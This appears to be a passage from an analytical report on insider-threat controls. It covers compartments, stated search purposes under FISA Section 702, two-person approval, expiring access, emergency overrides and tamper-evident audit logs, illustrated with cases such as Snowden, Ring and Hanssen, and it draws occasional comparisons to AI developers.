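But agencies can share widely among analysts without sharing with everyone who has a clearance. They can't easily predict which analyst will need a report, but they can predict that a technician who maintains the network won't. Removing the technicians' access to the contents would have done almost nothing to limit the sharing the Commission wanted, and it would have made Teixeira's leak much harder. It would have done less to stop a disloyal analyst, who could have opened the same shared files that Snowden did. For analysts, sharing and security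 do conflict, and the tradeoff is hard to measure because nobody can count the leaks that compartments prevented or the attacks that agencies failed to prevent because of them.

### How much a compartment saves

When agencies enforce compartments, each employee can leak fewer files and fewer people can leak each file. In a hypothetical agency with 1,000 employees and 100 equally valuable files, one disloyal employee can take all 100 files if everyone can open everything. If the agency divides the files and employees evenly among ten compartments, with each employee in exactly one, the same employee can take only ten. Only 100 people can then leak any given file, down from 1,000, so investigators also have fewer suspects.

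Suppose five of the 1,000 employees are administrators who can still open everything. If the disloyal employee is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the average loss rises only from 10 files to 10.45, but the worst possible loss goes back to 100. That average is probably too low, because someone planning a large theft has a reason to seek one of those five jobs. Snowden spent months applying for other positions at the NSA after he had begun to copy documents.

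The saving also depends on secrets that an agency can divide. An AI model's weights are much harder to divide, since a thief needs essentially the whole set to run the model.

Compartments do not restrict what the 100 people inside do with their ten files. The NSA employee who looked up his former girlfriend had legitimate access to the system he used. Halving the number of people with that access would have halved the number who could do the same, but each remaining person could still have searched for a former girlfriend as easily as for a foreign spy.

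## Requiring a stated purpose for each search

Members of a compartment can search it for whatever they like, so some organisations also make them record a reason for each search. Giving a reason may make an honest user stop and think, but a dishonest user can type a false one and a bored user can type something meaningless.

The best evidence on whether stated reasons work comes from the FBI. It required no written reason for its most sensitive searches until 2019, when it introduced a menu of reasons. In 2021 it began to require typed explanations. Government lawyers checked samples of the searches throughout this period.

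### What a reviewer can check

Systems ask for reasons in several forms, and some are much easier to check than others. The entries in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Investigation" | Very little, unless the user chooses to give details |
| Menu | "Subject of an open case" | Whether the category fits the person searched for |
| Case number | "24-1187" | Whether the case exists, whether the user works on it and whether the person appears in it |
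| Written factual basis | "This number called the suspect twice on 3 March" | Whether the facts are true and whether they justify the search |

A stated purpose such as "investigation" is almost useless to a reviewer, because hardly any record could show it to be false. Having users pick a reason from a menu makes reasons easy to count, so a supervisor could notice that one officer runs half of a police force's missing-person searches, but it also gives dishonest users a list of acceptable answers.

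If a search requires a case number, a computer can confirm that the case is open and that the user is assigned to it. An officer can still enter the number of an unrelated real case, so someone has to check whether the person searched for is connected to that case. A written factual basis gives the reviewer the most information, but it takes the longest to write, and the reviewer needs access to the case file.

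### A rule that includes the purpose

Bell and LaPadula's rule for compartments does not include the reason for access. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) proposed a rule that does in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*. They had in mind companies that promise customers to use their details only for a specific purpose, such as billing. Bertino, Li and Byun pointed out in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection* that such a promise is about what the data is used for, and only incidentally about which employee opens it.

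The organisation first arranges its purposes in a tree, with each broad purpose above the narrower ones it includes. A police force might use this tree:

- Police work
  - Traffic stops
  - Investigations
    - Thefts
    - Missing persons
  - Permit checks
    - Gun permits
    - Taxi permits

It then attaches a set of allowed purposes, A, to each piece of data, along with a set of prohibited purposes, P. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, included explicit prohibitions so that privacy officers could rule out particular uses. When a user states a purpose s, the computer grants access only if

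s ∈ below(A) and s ∉ below(P) ∪ above(P).

Here, below(A) means the purposes in A and everything beneath them in the tree, and above(P) means the purposes in P and everything above them. The stated purpose must fall under an allowed purpose and cannot fall under or include a prohibited one.

Suppose the force allows "police work" as a purpose for opening criminal histories but prohibits "gun permits", much as California does for its police network.

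| Stated purpose | Under an allowed purpose? | Under or over a prohibited one? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | Yes | No | Granted |
| Taxi permits | Yes | No | Granted |
| Gun permits | Yes | Yes, it is prohibited itself | Refused |
| Permit checks | Yes | Yes, it includes gun permits | Refused |
| Police work | Yes | Yes, it includes gun permits | Refused |

The computer refuses "permit checks" as a purpose, even though taxi permit checks are allowed, because an officer could run prohibited gun permit checks under the same heading. Users therefore have to be specific, at least when a broad purpose would also cover something prohibited.

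The rule would have blocked the Los Angeles gun permit checks if staff had stated that purpose, but not if they had typed "thefts". Byun and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the purposes a user may claim to those that fit the user's role, so a licensing clerk can't claim to be investigating a theft. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* also takes the circumstances of the request into account. But a detective who investigates thefts can still give that purpose when looking up a former girlfriend.

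Part of the problem is that these systems usually treat a purpose as a label with no defined meaning, as *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) points out. The system records where "missing persons" sits in the tree but not what looking for a missing person involves. The paper proposes also checking whether the user can achieve the stated purpose. An officer who claims to be tracing a missing person when there is no missing-person report would presumably fail that check.

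### One search can fit several purposes

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. The paper models planning with a version of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of someone choosing actions with uncertain results to gain as much as possible. An auditor can then check whether someone pursuing the stated purpose would have taken the logged actions.

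Suppose a detective says that she is trying to identify the owner of an abandoned car. Identifying the owner is worth 100 points. A search of the plate register costs 1 point and succeeds nine times in ten, while knocking on doors costs 20 points and succeeds three times in ten. The expected gains are

- register search: 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89
- knocking on doors: 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10

so the best plan starts with the search. Once she has the owner's name, running the same search again gains nothing and costs a point. If the log shows that she repeated it every evening for a week, she was not following the best plan for the purpose she gave, and an auditor has good grounds to question her. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant actions from their definition, so the repeated searches would not count as being for her purpose even if they cost nothing.

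But suppose an officer searches for the plate once because he finds the driver attractive. His best plan also starts with the register, so the log contains the same single entry. The officers' next steps might distinguish them, because the detective should contact the owner about the car and the other officer has no reason to mention it.

A log can therefore rule out a stated purpose much more easily than confirm one. People also have mixed motives. A detective may have a proper reason to search for a suspect and also be curious about him, and both motives lead to the same search.

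The auditor also needs a good model of the job. It may be possible to write one for traffic stops, where officers do much the same thing every time. It would be much harder for an intelligence analyst following a hunch, or for an AI researcher whose work is to try questions nobody has tried. People doing such work run many searches that lead nowhere, and an auditor using a model of efficient planning would flag a lot of those searches.

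### The FBI's standard for searching Section 702 data

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures every year but does not issue a warrant for each target. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

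The government may not target Americans under this law, but it does collect messages between Americans and its targets. FBI staff can then search the bureau's share of the collection, which covers about 3 per cent of the targets, for an American's name, phone number or email address. The bureau calls these searches "U.S. person queries", a term that also covers searches for some companies.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the standard each search must meet. The user must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find some, and design the search to avoid bringing up unnecessary material. According to ODNI (2026), the agencies must apply the likelihood test to every search of Section 702 data, whether or not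 it concerns an American.

The department's lawyers apply the purpose requirement strictly. One FBI user ran 43 searches just to find junk mail and mark it as reviewed. The searches posed little risk to anyone's privacy, but the lawyers counted all 43 as violations because the user was not looking for foreign intelligence. The court later approved an exception for junk mail.

### The menu of reasons

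The department's lawyers found few problems in the early years, but a growing number of improper searches from about 2016. They attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already made staff explain in writing why they were searching for an American. The FBI did not, which made its searches harder to review. In 2018 the court ruled that the bureau's procedures, as its staff carried them out, violated the statute and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

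In 2019 the FBI changed its systems to hide the contents of any search results until the user gave a reason. Users could type a reason or choose a common one from a menu, such as that the person they searched for was the subject of an investigation or was in contact with a target.

The improper searches continued. In 2020 and 2021 the department reported searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, and members of Congress. FBI staff also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In each case, the user lacked specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign intelligence or, as the rules then allowed, evidence of a crime.

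The donor searches were a "batch job", in which a user runs many searches at once under a single justification, so one bad justification could produce thousands of violations. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". It also doubted that choosing a menu item counted as the written statement of facts that the FBI's own procedures required.

Many users had no purpose for searching Section 702 data because they did not know they were searching it. The FBI's systems included this data in every search unless the user opted out. The bureau chose this default so that staff would not miss a threat.

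### What changed from 2021

The FBI, the department and Congress then made a series of changes in under three years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June to August 2021 | Users must opt in to search Section 702 data |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve any batch of 100 or more searches |
| Autumn 2021 | Users must type the specific facts behind a search for an American before they read the contents |
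| 2022 | Yearly training becomes compulsory |
| March 2022 | Senior officials or lawyers must approve searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and other sensitive subjects |
| June 2023 | Repeated negligence brings growing penalties |
| September 2023 | Users must type the facts before the search runs, and a lawyer must approve every batch |
| April 2024 | A new law requires approval of nearly every search for an American, and an audit of all of them |

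In September 2023, the FBI began requiring users to type a reason earlier in the search process because some had found ways to read the results without entering one. Until then, FBI staff could also see non-content information, such as who had contacted whom, without giving a reason, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Staff at the board, a federal privacy watchdog, wrote the report, and the board did not vote on it.

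The number of searches for Americans fell by more than 99 per cent from its peak in 2021 to 2024:

| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The share of improper searches also fell. The department's lawyers found that about 9.4 per cent of the searches they reviewed failed the standard in 2021 and 3.1 per cent in 2022. In the year after the April 2024 law, less than 1 per cent did.

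That year's errors were also of a different kind. Of 9,089 searches for Americans, 127 broke some rule, including 68 that failed the standard itself. In 37 of the 68, the user had mistyped the search term, which counts as a failure because the FBI has no facts about whoever uses the mistyped number or address. In another 13, the user searched more broadly than the lawyer had approved, usually by leaving out an agreed limit. Only in the remaining 18, about one in 500 of all the searches, did the user lack enough facts to justify the search they meant to run.

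### Reading the numbers

The peak in 2021 is misleading. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one user looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat ran nearly all of the searches in the first half of that year, in several large batches. The total fell by 93 per cent in the second half, after the FBI made users opt in, but it would have fallen steeply anyway once those batches ended. Comparing 2020 with 2022 is fairer and still shows a drop of 86 per cent.

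The annual totals also count each search term once, however often staff used it. This is one reason the lawyers could review 9,089 searches in one year, although the published total for an overlapping year was only 5,518. The board's two half-year figures for 2021 add up to 3,394,053, about 430,000 more than the annual total in the table, probably because they include repeated terms.

The failure rates are harder to compare. Before April 2024 the lawyers usually reviewed searches from short periods at twenty to thirty field offices, and the pandemic limited their visits. In a small sample, one person's mistakes can also distort the rate. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29 per cent of the FBI's searches broke some rule, but without one analyst's errors the figure would have been 1.61 per cent. The recent rate is much more reliable because since April 2024 the lawyers have checked every search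 that the FBI labels as being for an American.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' findings and did not judge individual searches itself. Its review covered only one year under the new law, and it declined to conclude that the problem was over.

### How much the typed reason contributed

Because the changes came so close together, nobody can say exactly how much the typed reason achieved. The inspector general thought it probably helped by making staff think about the standard before they searched and by giving reviewers something to check. The inspector general was more definite about the opt-in setting, saying it had a "major impact". The approval rule for batches also seems to have worked very well. Batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021, but after September 2023 the lawyers found only two batch searches that failed the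 standard.

Two of the FBI's own audits suggest that some of the improvement probably came from the other changes. In a sample from April 2020 to March 2021, 82 per cent of searches met the standard. In a smaller sample from July 2021 to March 2022, 96 per cent did. The second period began some months before staff had to type their reasons, and the FBI could hardly have reached 96 per cent overall if searches in those months had still been failing at the old rate. This evidence is rough because both samples included searches of other surveillance data.

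The typed reason may have helped reviewers more than it changed the totals. Reviewers often question FBI staff weeks or months after a search, and if no written reason was required, the staff may no longer remember why they ran it. One mid-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those for foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that they liked having a record made at the time of the search because it gave them "top cover" if anyone questioned it later.

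### Searches that nobody ran, and searches that nobody logged

Some FBI and department officials worry that staff now search too little and could miss a threat. They suggested that staff are put off by the paperwork, tired of answering auditors, and afraid of losing their access, which some call "FISA jail". The evidence for this is weak, because nobody has studied why searches declined, and none of the people interviewed who run searches said they were reluctant themselves. Minnesota's auditors were similarly unsure why searches of driver records fell after a warning about misuse.

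The department has also heard anecdotally that some FBI staff read through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. If so, the rules may have slightly reduced privacy in those cases, because someone who reads by hand sees more people's messages and never has to give a reason.

In August 2024 the department's lawyers learned of another gap, involving a filter in the FBI's main system. The filter let users pick a person from a list of those in contact with a target and read that person's communications. The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was a search. The system had not recorded these searches or prompted users for a reason, so nobody could work out how many there had been or how many were about Americans. Most were probably proper, since the filter only narrowed a search the user had already made. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and restored it after changing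 the system to log each use and show the usual prompts.

The safeguards also depend on users to say when they are searching for an American. In 2021 the lawyers found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label, and over 90 per cent of these errors removed protection from an American. In samples taken after April 2024, 66 of the searches labelled as foreign, about 0.6 per cent, were for Americans. One user with outdated guidance made 37 of these errors. Most of the 66 look like honest mistakes, but a user could also choose the wrong label on purpose to avoid giving a reason.

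### The law in 2026

The 2024 law required the department to audit every search for an American, but that requirement was due to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the department continue the audits after that, and the FBI replied that it would keep working with the lawyers to review all of these searches.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps that approval in force until it expires. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies must still hand over the data. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

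In November, senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, its supporters wanted to restore it through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the programme took its seats. Congress had not decided as of 18 November. EFF and more than 25 other groups oppose using the defence bill and want the government to get a court order before it searches for an American's private communications. A judge would then decide whether the stated reason was good enough, a decision an FBI lawyer makes now.

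### Licence-plate readers

Licence-plate readers are cameras that record which cars pass and when. Flock Safety, one of the main American suppliers, lets police forces search other forces' cameras. An officer who wants to follow a former partner can learn more from such a network than from a driver database, because it shows where a car has been as well as where its owner lives. EFF's suspicion about the misuse of plate readers is therefore plausible but unproven.

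The FBI's experience would be hard to repeat on a camera network shared between police forces. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched Section 702 data in the year after the 2024 law, and they all worked for one organisation whose lawyers could look up the case. When one police force searches another's cameras, the force that owns them sees the stated reason but normally can't see the file behind it. If the officer types "investigation", the owning force has nothing to check. A menu of offences would not help much, since an officer tracking a former partner could choose "stolen vehicle". A case number would be better, but only if someone at the officer's own force compared it with the plate.

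### When a reason becomes a formality

The FBI's improvement is mostly evidence that requiring an explanation reduces mistakes, and much weaker evidence that it stops insiders who intend to lie. Staff had misunderstood the standard or searched the data without realising it, and they had little reason to hide what they were doing. Trying to write an explanation helps such people notice that they have no facts to support the search.

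Users find it harder to lie about the purpose of a search when they must give facts to support it. The married Queensland detectives who ran searches for a private investigator could easily have picked "investigation" from a menu. To give a factual basis, they would have had to invent a link between a stranger and a real case, and a reviewer could have opened the case file and found no such link. Inventing a link also makes it harder for a user to claim later that the search was an innocent mistake.

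Requiring a reason only deters people who expect someone to check it. If reviewers never question "investigation", staff will soon learn that it is enough, and honest and dishonest users alike will type it. The FBI's auditors have developed a training tool that scores a proposed search for risk, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help staff write acceptable justifications. That might prevent careless errors, but a reviewer also learns less about what the user had in mind when software has polished the reason.

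The number of searches also affects whether reviewers can read every stated reason. The 9,089 searches in the year after the 2024 law come to about 175 a week. If each took ten minutes to review, one person could check a week's searches in about 29 hours. At the 2020 rate of about 16,400 a week, the work would take nearly 70 full-time reviewers. An organisation with that many searches has to choose which reasons to read, and its staff will know that most of the reasons they type go unread.

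## Second-person approval, temporary access and emergency override

If nobody reads the stated reason for a request, a false reason gets someone access as easily as a true one. Two-party approval requires a second authorised person to read the reason and agree before access opens. Temporary access then closes when the task ends. Hospitals also need a way to bypass approval, because a doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait for a colleague to answer a request.

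### From request to record

Suppose an engineer at a cloud company has to repair a customer's damaged database. She asks for two hours of access to the database and gives the number of the customer's fault report. The request goes to a colleague who has authority over the database but no stake in the repair. He checks that the fault report exists, that the repair is her job and that she has to read the customer's data to do it. He can refuse or allow less access than she asked for. If he agrees, the system gives her access to that database only. It records her request, his decision and her commands so an auditor can later question either of them.

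This approver leaves once he has agreed, so the engineer could still copy the customer's data during her two hours. The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

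The US Navy adopted two-person control for its encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold some to the Soviet Union, as the security expert Bruce Schneier recalled in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (2013). Schneier called the measure effective but expensive. Clive Robinson, a commenter on the post, doubted that it would suit systems administrators. The Navy's keys were physical objects, and a colleague could watch someone handle them according to a set procedure. Administrators often fix faults that have no written procedure, and they can easily copy data without anyone seeing it move.

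### The NSA's two-person rule

In June 2013, soon after newspapers published Snowden's first documents, NSA director Keith Alexander told the House Select Intelligence Committee that the agency was working on a two-person rule for systems administrators. In July he said an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency had also locked its server rooms and required people to enter in pairs, but it had some 15,000 sites to fix. According to VOA, the agency later expanded its plans to 41 technical measures, including two-person control of every place where someone could access data.

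The Department of Defense Inspector General checked some of this work in 2016 and found that the NSA had only partly carried out the rule for its data centres and machine rooms. Inspectors visited four sites and saw unlocked server racks at three of them. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of the measures, which by then numbered 40, but some of those 34 were only partly done. A senior NSA official told the inspectors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency defended its progress as "a good news story", given how quickly it had to act.

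Two years later the NSA's inspector general also found that the agency had not properly implemented the rule, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeats the finding, nine years after Alexander announced the rule. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) lists unfinished recommendations only by number, so the public can't tell whether the agency has since fixed the problem.

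These findings concern rooms and equipment. Snowden gathered documents over the network, so a second person at the server-room door would not have seen him do it. Alexander had also promised that administrators would watch each other's work, which is harder to arrange than a lock and much harder for an inspector to check.

### Access that expires

The Department of Defense Inspector General also tried to find out how many people at the NSA held administrator privileges. The agency had kept count on a spreadsheet that it no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the NSA revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply by email with a justification. The number of privileged users then rose steadily until 2016. Standing access tends to grow like this because people ask for it when they need it and have no reason to give it back.

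When access expires automatically, nobody has to remember to remove it. Google denies staff access to its systems by default, and any access it grants is temporary and no wider than the person's role requires. Staff can't open customer data unless someone else approves the request. For the live systems that run its services, Google uses a set of tools called NoPe, which can require a business justification and another person's approval. Google acknowledges that it might not be able to remove its engineers' access completely, because they have to keep those services running.

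If an engineer needs access for four two-hour jobs a month, temporary access would be open for 96 hours a year, while standing access would be open for all 8,760. With temporary access, someone who stole her password could use it directly for only about 1 per cent of the year. The time limit does less to stop the engineer herself, who can request access when it suits her and misuse it within the two hours.

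Companies often tie each grant of access to a ticket, an entry in the system they use to track work. Google sells its cloud customers a tool that can require a second person to approve temporary access, or let software approve a request after checking the ticket. Automatic approval saves time but removes the second person, so an engineer who can open her own ticket can in effect approve her own request.

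Google's engineers also want to replace direct human access to live systems, wherever they can, with tools that make predictable, controlled changes. They call this approach "Zero Touch". An engineer who can only press a button to restart a server can't browse the files on it, so the tool itself limits her to the approved purpose. This suits tasks that someone can specify in advance. Such a tool would be much harder to build for a researcher who doesn't yet know what she will need to ask.

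Google's descriptions show how it intends its controls to work, but they are not evidence of how often approvers refuse requests or catch abuse.

### Standing access at Ring

Ring sells home security cameras, which many customers put in bedrooms and children's rooms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company in 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Ring at first let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch any customer's videos, and until July 2017 it did not restrict downloading them.

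Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom", and often watched for an hour or more a day. Ring's systems did not detect this, but a colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after realising that the man was watching just "pretty girls".

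Ring then narrowed access in stages:

| Date | Change | Misuse reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Customer service staff need the customer's consent, but hundreds of others keep full access | An employee watches a colleague's videos in January 2018 |
| February 2018 | Engineers need a business reason | An employee tells a customer's former husband about her recordings in May 2018 |
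| February 2019 | Most staff need the customer's consent | An employee who had given people cameras and secretly watched them from March 2018 continues until September 2019 |

A contractor in Ukraine also built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems in February 2018 to try to reach customers' videos. Some insiders therefore looked for ways around the narrower rules, but nobody can say how far misuse fell, because Ring had no basic monitoring for improper access before February 2019. Ring learned of all these cases because someone reported them, and the FTC thought it highly likely that many others went undetected.

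No court tested the complaint's allegations at trial. According to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023), the proposed settlement would require Ring to pay $5.8 million, delete data products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and adopt new privacy and security measures.

The consent rule made the customer the second person who had to approve access. Customers may know little about the engineering, but unlike a colleague, they have a strong interest in refusing strangers who want to watch their bedrooms. An AI developer has no such customer to ask when an employee wants to question a model about a virus.

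### Emergency override in hospitals

A hospital that lets staff override a block on a patient's record, and reviews their reasons only afterwards, accepts that some staff will snoop because a patient could die if staff were locked out.

The review works only if staff rarely use the override. Suppose that staff across a group of hospitals use it 300,000 times in a month, mostly to open records they need for ordinary work. At one minute each, reviewing those uses would take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for some 30 people. If 100 of the uses were snooping, a reviewer would find one in every 3,000 entries, and would probably have stopped reading carefully long before reaching it. With only 50 uses a month, ten of them snooping, one entry in five would be a problem. Staff who see the warning several times a day also stop reading it and click through out of habit, so a snooper who does the same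 doesn't stand out.

When staff override that often for ordinary work, the normal permissions don't fit the way the hospital works. The hospital can use the log to identify routine exceptions and make them part of normal access. Some staff can then open more records without giving a reason, but the remaining overrides will be few enough to check.

AI developers have fewer emergencies of this kind than hospitals do. Someone evaluating a model can usually wait an hour for approval, and an insider who faked an emergency could do much more harm than a hospital clerk who looks at patient records out of curiosity.

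### Why approvers say yes

Refusing a request may delay urgent work and annoy a colleague, while agreeing to it usually has no consequences for the approver unless something goes wrong. Forty requests a day at five minutes each would take more than three hours, and few approvers have that much time on top of their normal work. Approvers with that many requests are likely to start approving the ones from people they know without reading them.

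Approvers also need to know what a proper request looks like. The Ring supervisor received a report of the misconduct but thought it was normal engineering work. The administrator who asked Snowden why his drive was so full accepted an answer that fitted Snowden's duties. The FBI's approval rule for batch searches worked better, perhaps because the approvers were lawyers who knew the legal standard. The Department of Defense Inspector General recommended procedures to make approvers at the NSA grant privileges consistently, and the NSA agreed but did not specify what it would do.

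The people who know the work best are usually the requester's close colleagues, who are also the least independent. Two engineers who approve each other's requests every day have a reason to be lenient, because if one refuses a request, the other may do the same in return. Another reader of Schneier's post expected administrators who worked in pairs to come to trust and defer to each other, and suggested rotating them every few months. A third expected the second person to stand there playing with their phone. These readers were guessing, but colleagues can be quick to do each other favours, as the police officers were when they checked number plates for a jealous Colorado marshal.

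Sharing passwords defeats second-person approval, because an insider with an approver's credentials can make a request and approve it alone. Snowden persuaded colleagues to give him their credentials.

### What a second person adds

Suppose one employee in 1,000 is willing to misuse a system. If misuse always takes two such people, and the second is no more likely to be dishonest because the first is, the chance that a given pair will do it is

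1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This makes approval look a thousand times safer than trusting one person. But a dishonest requester doesn't need a dishonest approver if an honest one will overlook the problem. Let p be the chance that the requester is dishonest, c the chance that the approver would then collude, and m the chance that an honest approver misses a bad request. The chance that a dishonest requester gets approval is

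p × [c + (1 − c) × m].

With p at 1 in 1,000, and invented values for the rest:

| Approver | c | m | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the requester and never misses anything | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Close friend who never misses anything | 1 in 20 | 0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Unrelated, misses one bad request in five | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Unrelated, approves nearly everything | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | About 1 in 1,100 |

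Inattention does more damage than collusion in these examples. An approver who approves nine in ten bad requests is hardly better than none. An organisation gains more by giving approvers time to read requests than by vetting the approvers again.

Collusion becomes more likely when people can choose their partners, because two employees who share a grievance or both need money may find each other. If one is dishonest, the other is then more likely to be dishonest too. But a colleague who refuses to collude may report the attempt, and that risk may deter some insiders who would have acted alone.

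Requesters can also look for a lenient approver. Suppose ten people can approve a request, each has an independent one-in-five chance of letting a bad one through, and the requester can keep asking until someone agrees. The chance that at least one of them says yes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If the system instead picks one approver at random and treats a refusal as final, the chance falls back to one in five.

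## Logging and audit sampling

An approver decides before the work starts and has to trust the requester about what comes next. A log records what the requester then did. It has to be detailed enough to be useful, the people it records have to be unable to alter or delete it, and someone has to read at least a well-chosen sample of it.

### What the log should hold

Many logs record very little about each access. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) studied the patient record system at the University of Michigan's hospitals, whose log had four main fields: the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing laboratory reports. When German customs staff search police data, their service also logs the search terms, the reason, the number of results and the person who asked for the search, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Kontrolle unrechtmäßiger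 Datenbankabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden des Bundes* (2020), a government answer to questions from members of parliament.

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The person, confirmed at the time of use | An account name doesn't prove who was at the keyboard |
| Anyone who asked for the search | Staff run searches for colleagues, as they did for the jealous Colorado marshal |
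| Time and machine | The auditor can compare them with shifts and duties |
| Search terms and results | They show what the user wanted and what they got |
| Reason and task number | The auditor can compare the search with the task |
| Approver | The auditor can question the decision as well as the search |
| Copying, printing and exporting | Taking a file away is worse than reading it |

A case in Frankfurt shows why the first row matters. On 2 August 2018, someone at a police station there looked up a lawyer who had taken part in the trial of the NSU, a neo-Nazi terrorist group. About an hour and a half later, she received a threatening fax signed "NSU 2.0" that gave her private address and her daughter's name. Within eleven days, police found the search in their log under one officer's account. The officer said she did not remember it, and interviews with colleagues on her shift did not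 establish who had made it, according to the Hessischer Landtag's *Sachstand Ermittlungsverfahren Drohmailaffäre NSU 2.0*, a state government answer from May 2021.

A court later convicted a man over the threatening letters, but its verdict did not cover the police searches. In late 2023, more than five years after the first search, prosecutors were still investigating two former officers from the station and an unknown third person. The Hessischer Landtag's *Konsequenzen aus unberechtigten Datenabfragen und Chatgruppe mit neonazistischen und menschenverachtenden Inhalten* (2023) describes how the state had meanwhile changed its systems. Officers now log in to the search systems separately, so an unlocked computer no longer gives automatic access to them. They confirm each search on a phone with a fingerprint or their face, and must record when they are searching on someone else's behalf.

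Organisations also have to decide how long to keep logs. Investigators in the same affair wanted to know whether an outsider was behind two unexplained searches in Wiesbaden, but the connection data they needed had already been deleted on schedule under data protection rules. German customs keeps its search logs for a year. Berlin's police normally keep theirs for two, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Personenabfragen in Polizeidatenbanken* (2020). Neither period would have preserved the record of a search that an NSA employee made in 2004 and admitted to in 2011. Longer retention also has a drawback, because a log of who searched for whom is itself sensitive.

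Some systems don't log reads at all. Berlin's police kept no access log for their collection of arrest warrants. The government of Schleswig-Holstein answered no when asked whether its police logged who was responsible for every read access, according to *Datenmissbrauch durch Polizeibeamte und andere Landesbedienstete seit 2012*. An officer who only wants an address doesn't need to change a record, so a log of changes would miss nearly all the misuse in police databases.

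### Keeping the log away from the people in it

An administrator who can edit the log can delete evidence of their own misuse. To prevent this, the system can immediately send each entry to a separate machine, run by a different team, that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

The system can also make tampering visible by computing a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, and including it in the next entry before hashing that one. If someone later alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. That person could hide the change by recomputing every hash from entry 500 onward, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. These measures don't help if the administrator can stop the system from writing the entry at all.

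Whoever reviews the log should also be independent of the people whose access it records. In 2003 the FBI was relying on case agents to check who had opened their case files. Case agents know best who should have access to a file, but they have other work, and a disloyal agent would be checking his own access. In Berlin, a data protection unit in the police president's legal department does the checks. Its staff work for the police, but they don't depend on the detectives whose searches they question.

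### Robert Hanssen's searches for himself

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. For his last six years he worked at the State Department, where he had a computer connected to the FBI's case system and almost no supervision. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) found that he had run thousands of searches for sensitive information he had no need to know.

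Some of the searches were for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. He wanted to see whether the FBI was investigating him. He would have had trouble explaining these searches, but nobody asked him to. The system could produce an audit trail, and Justice Department regulations required the FBI to use it, but the bureau reviewed it only when somebody had alleged wrongdoing.

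In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's search for a Russian spy. He was the spy, but the investigators suspected a CIA officer, and Hanssen found out the man's name within a day. He started spying again that year, partly to warn the Russians about the investigation and partly because he was short of money. Most of what he gave them this time came from the case system.

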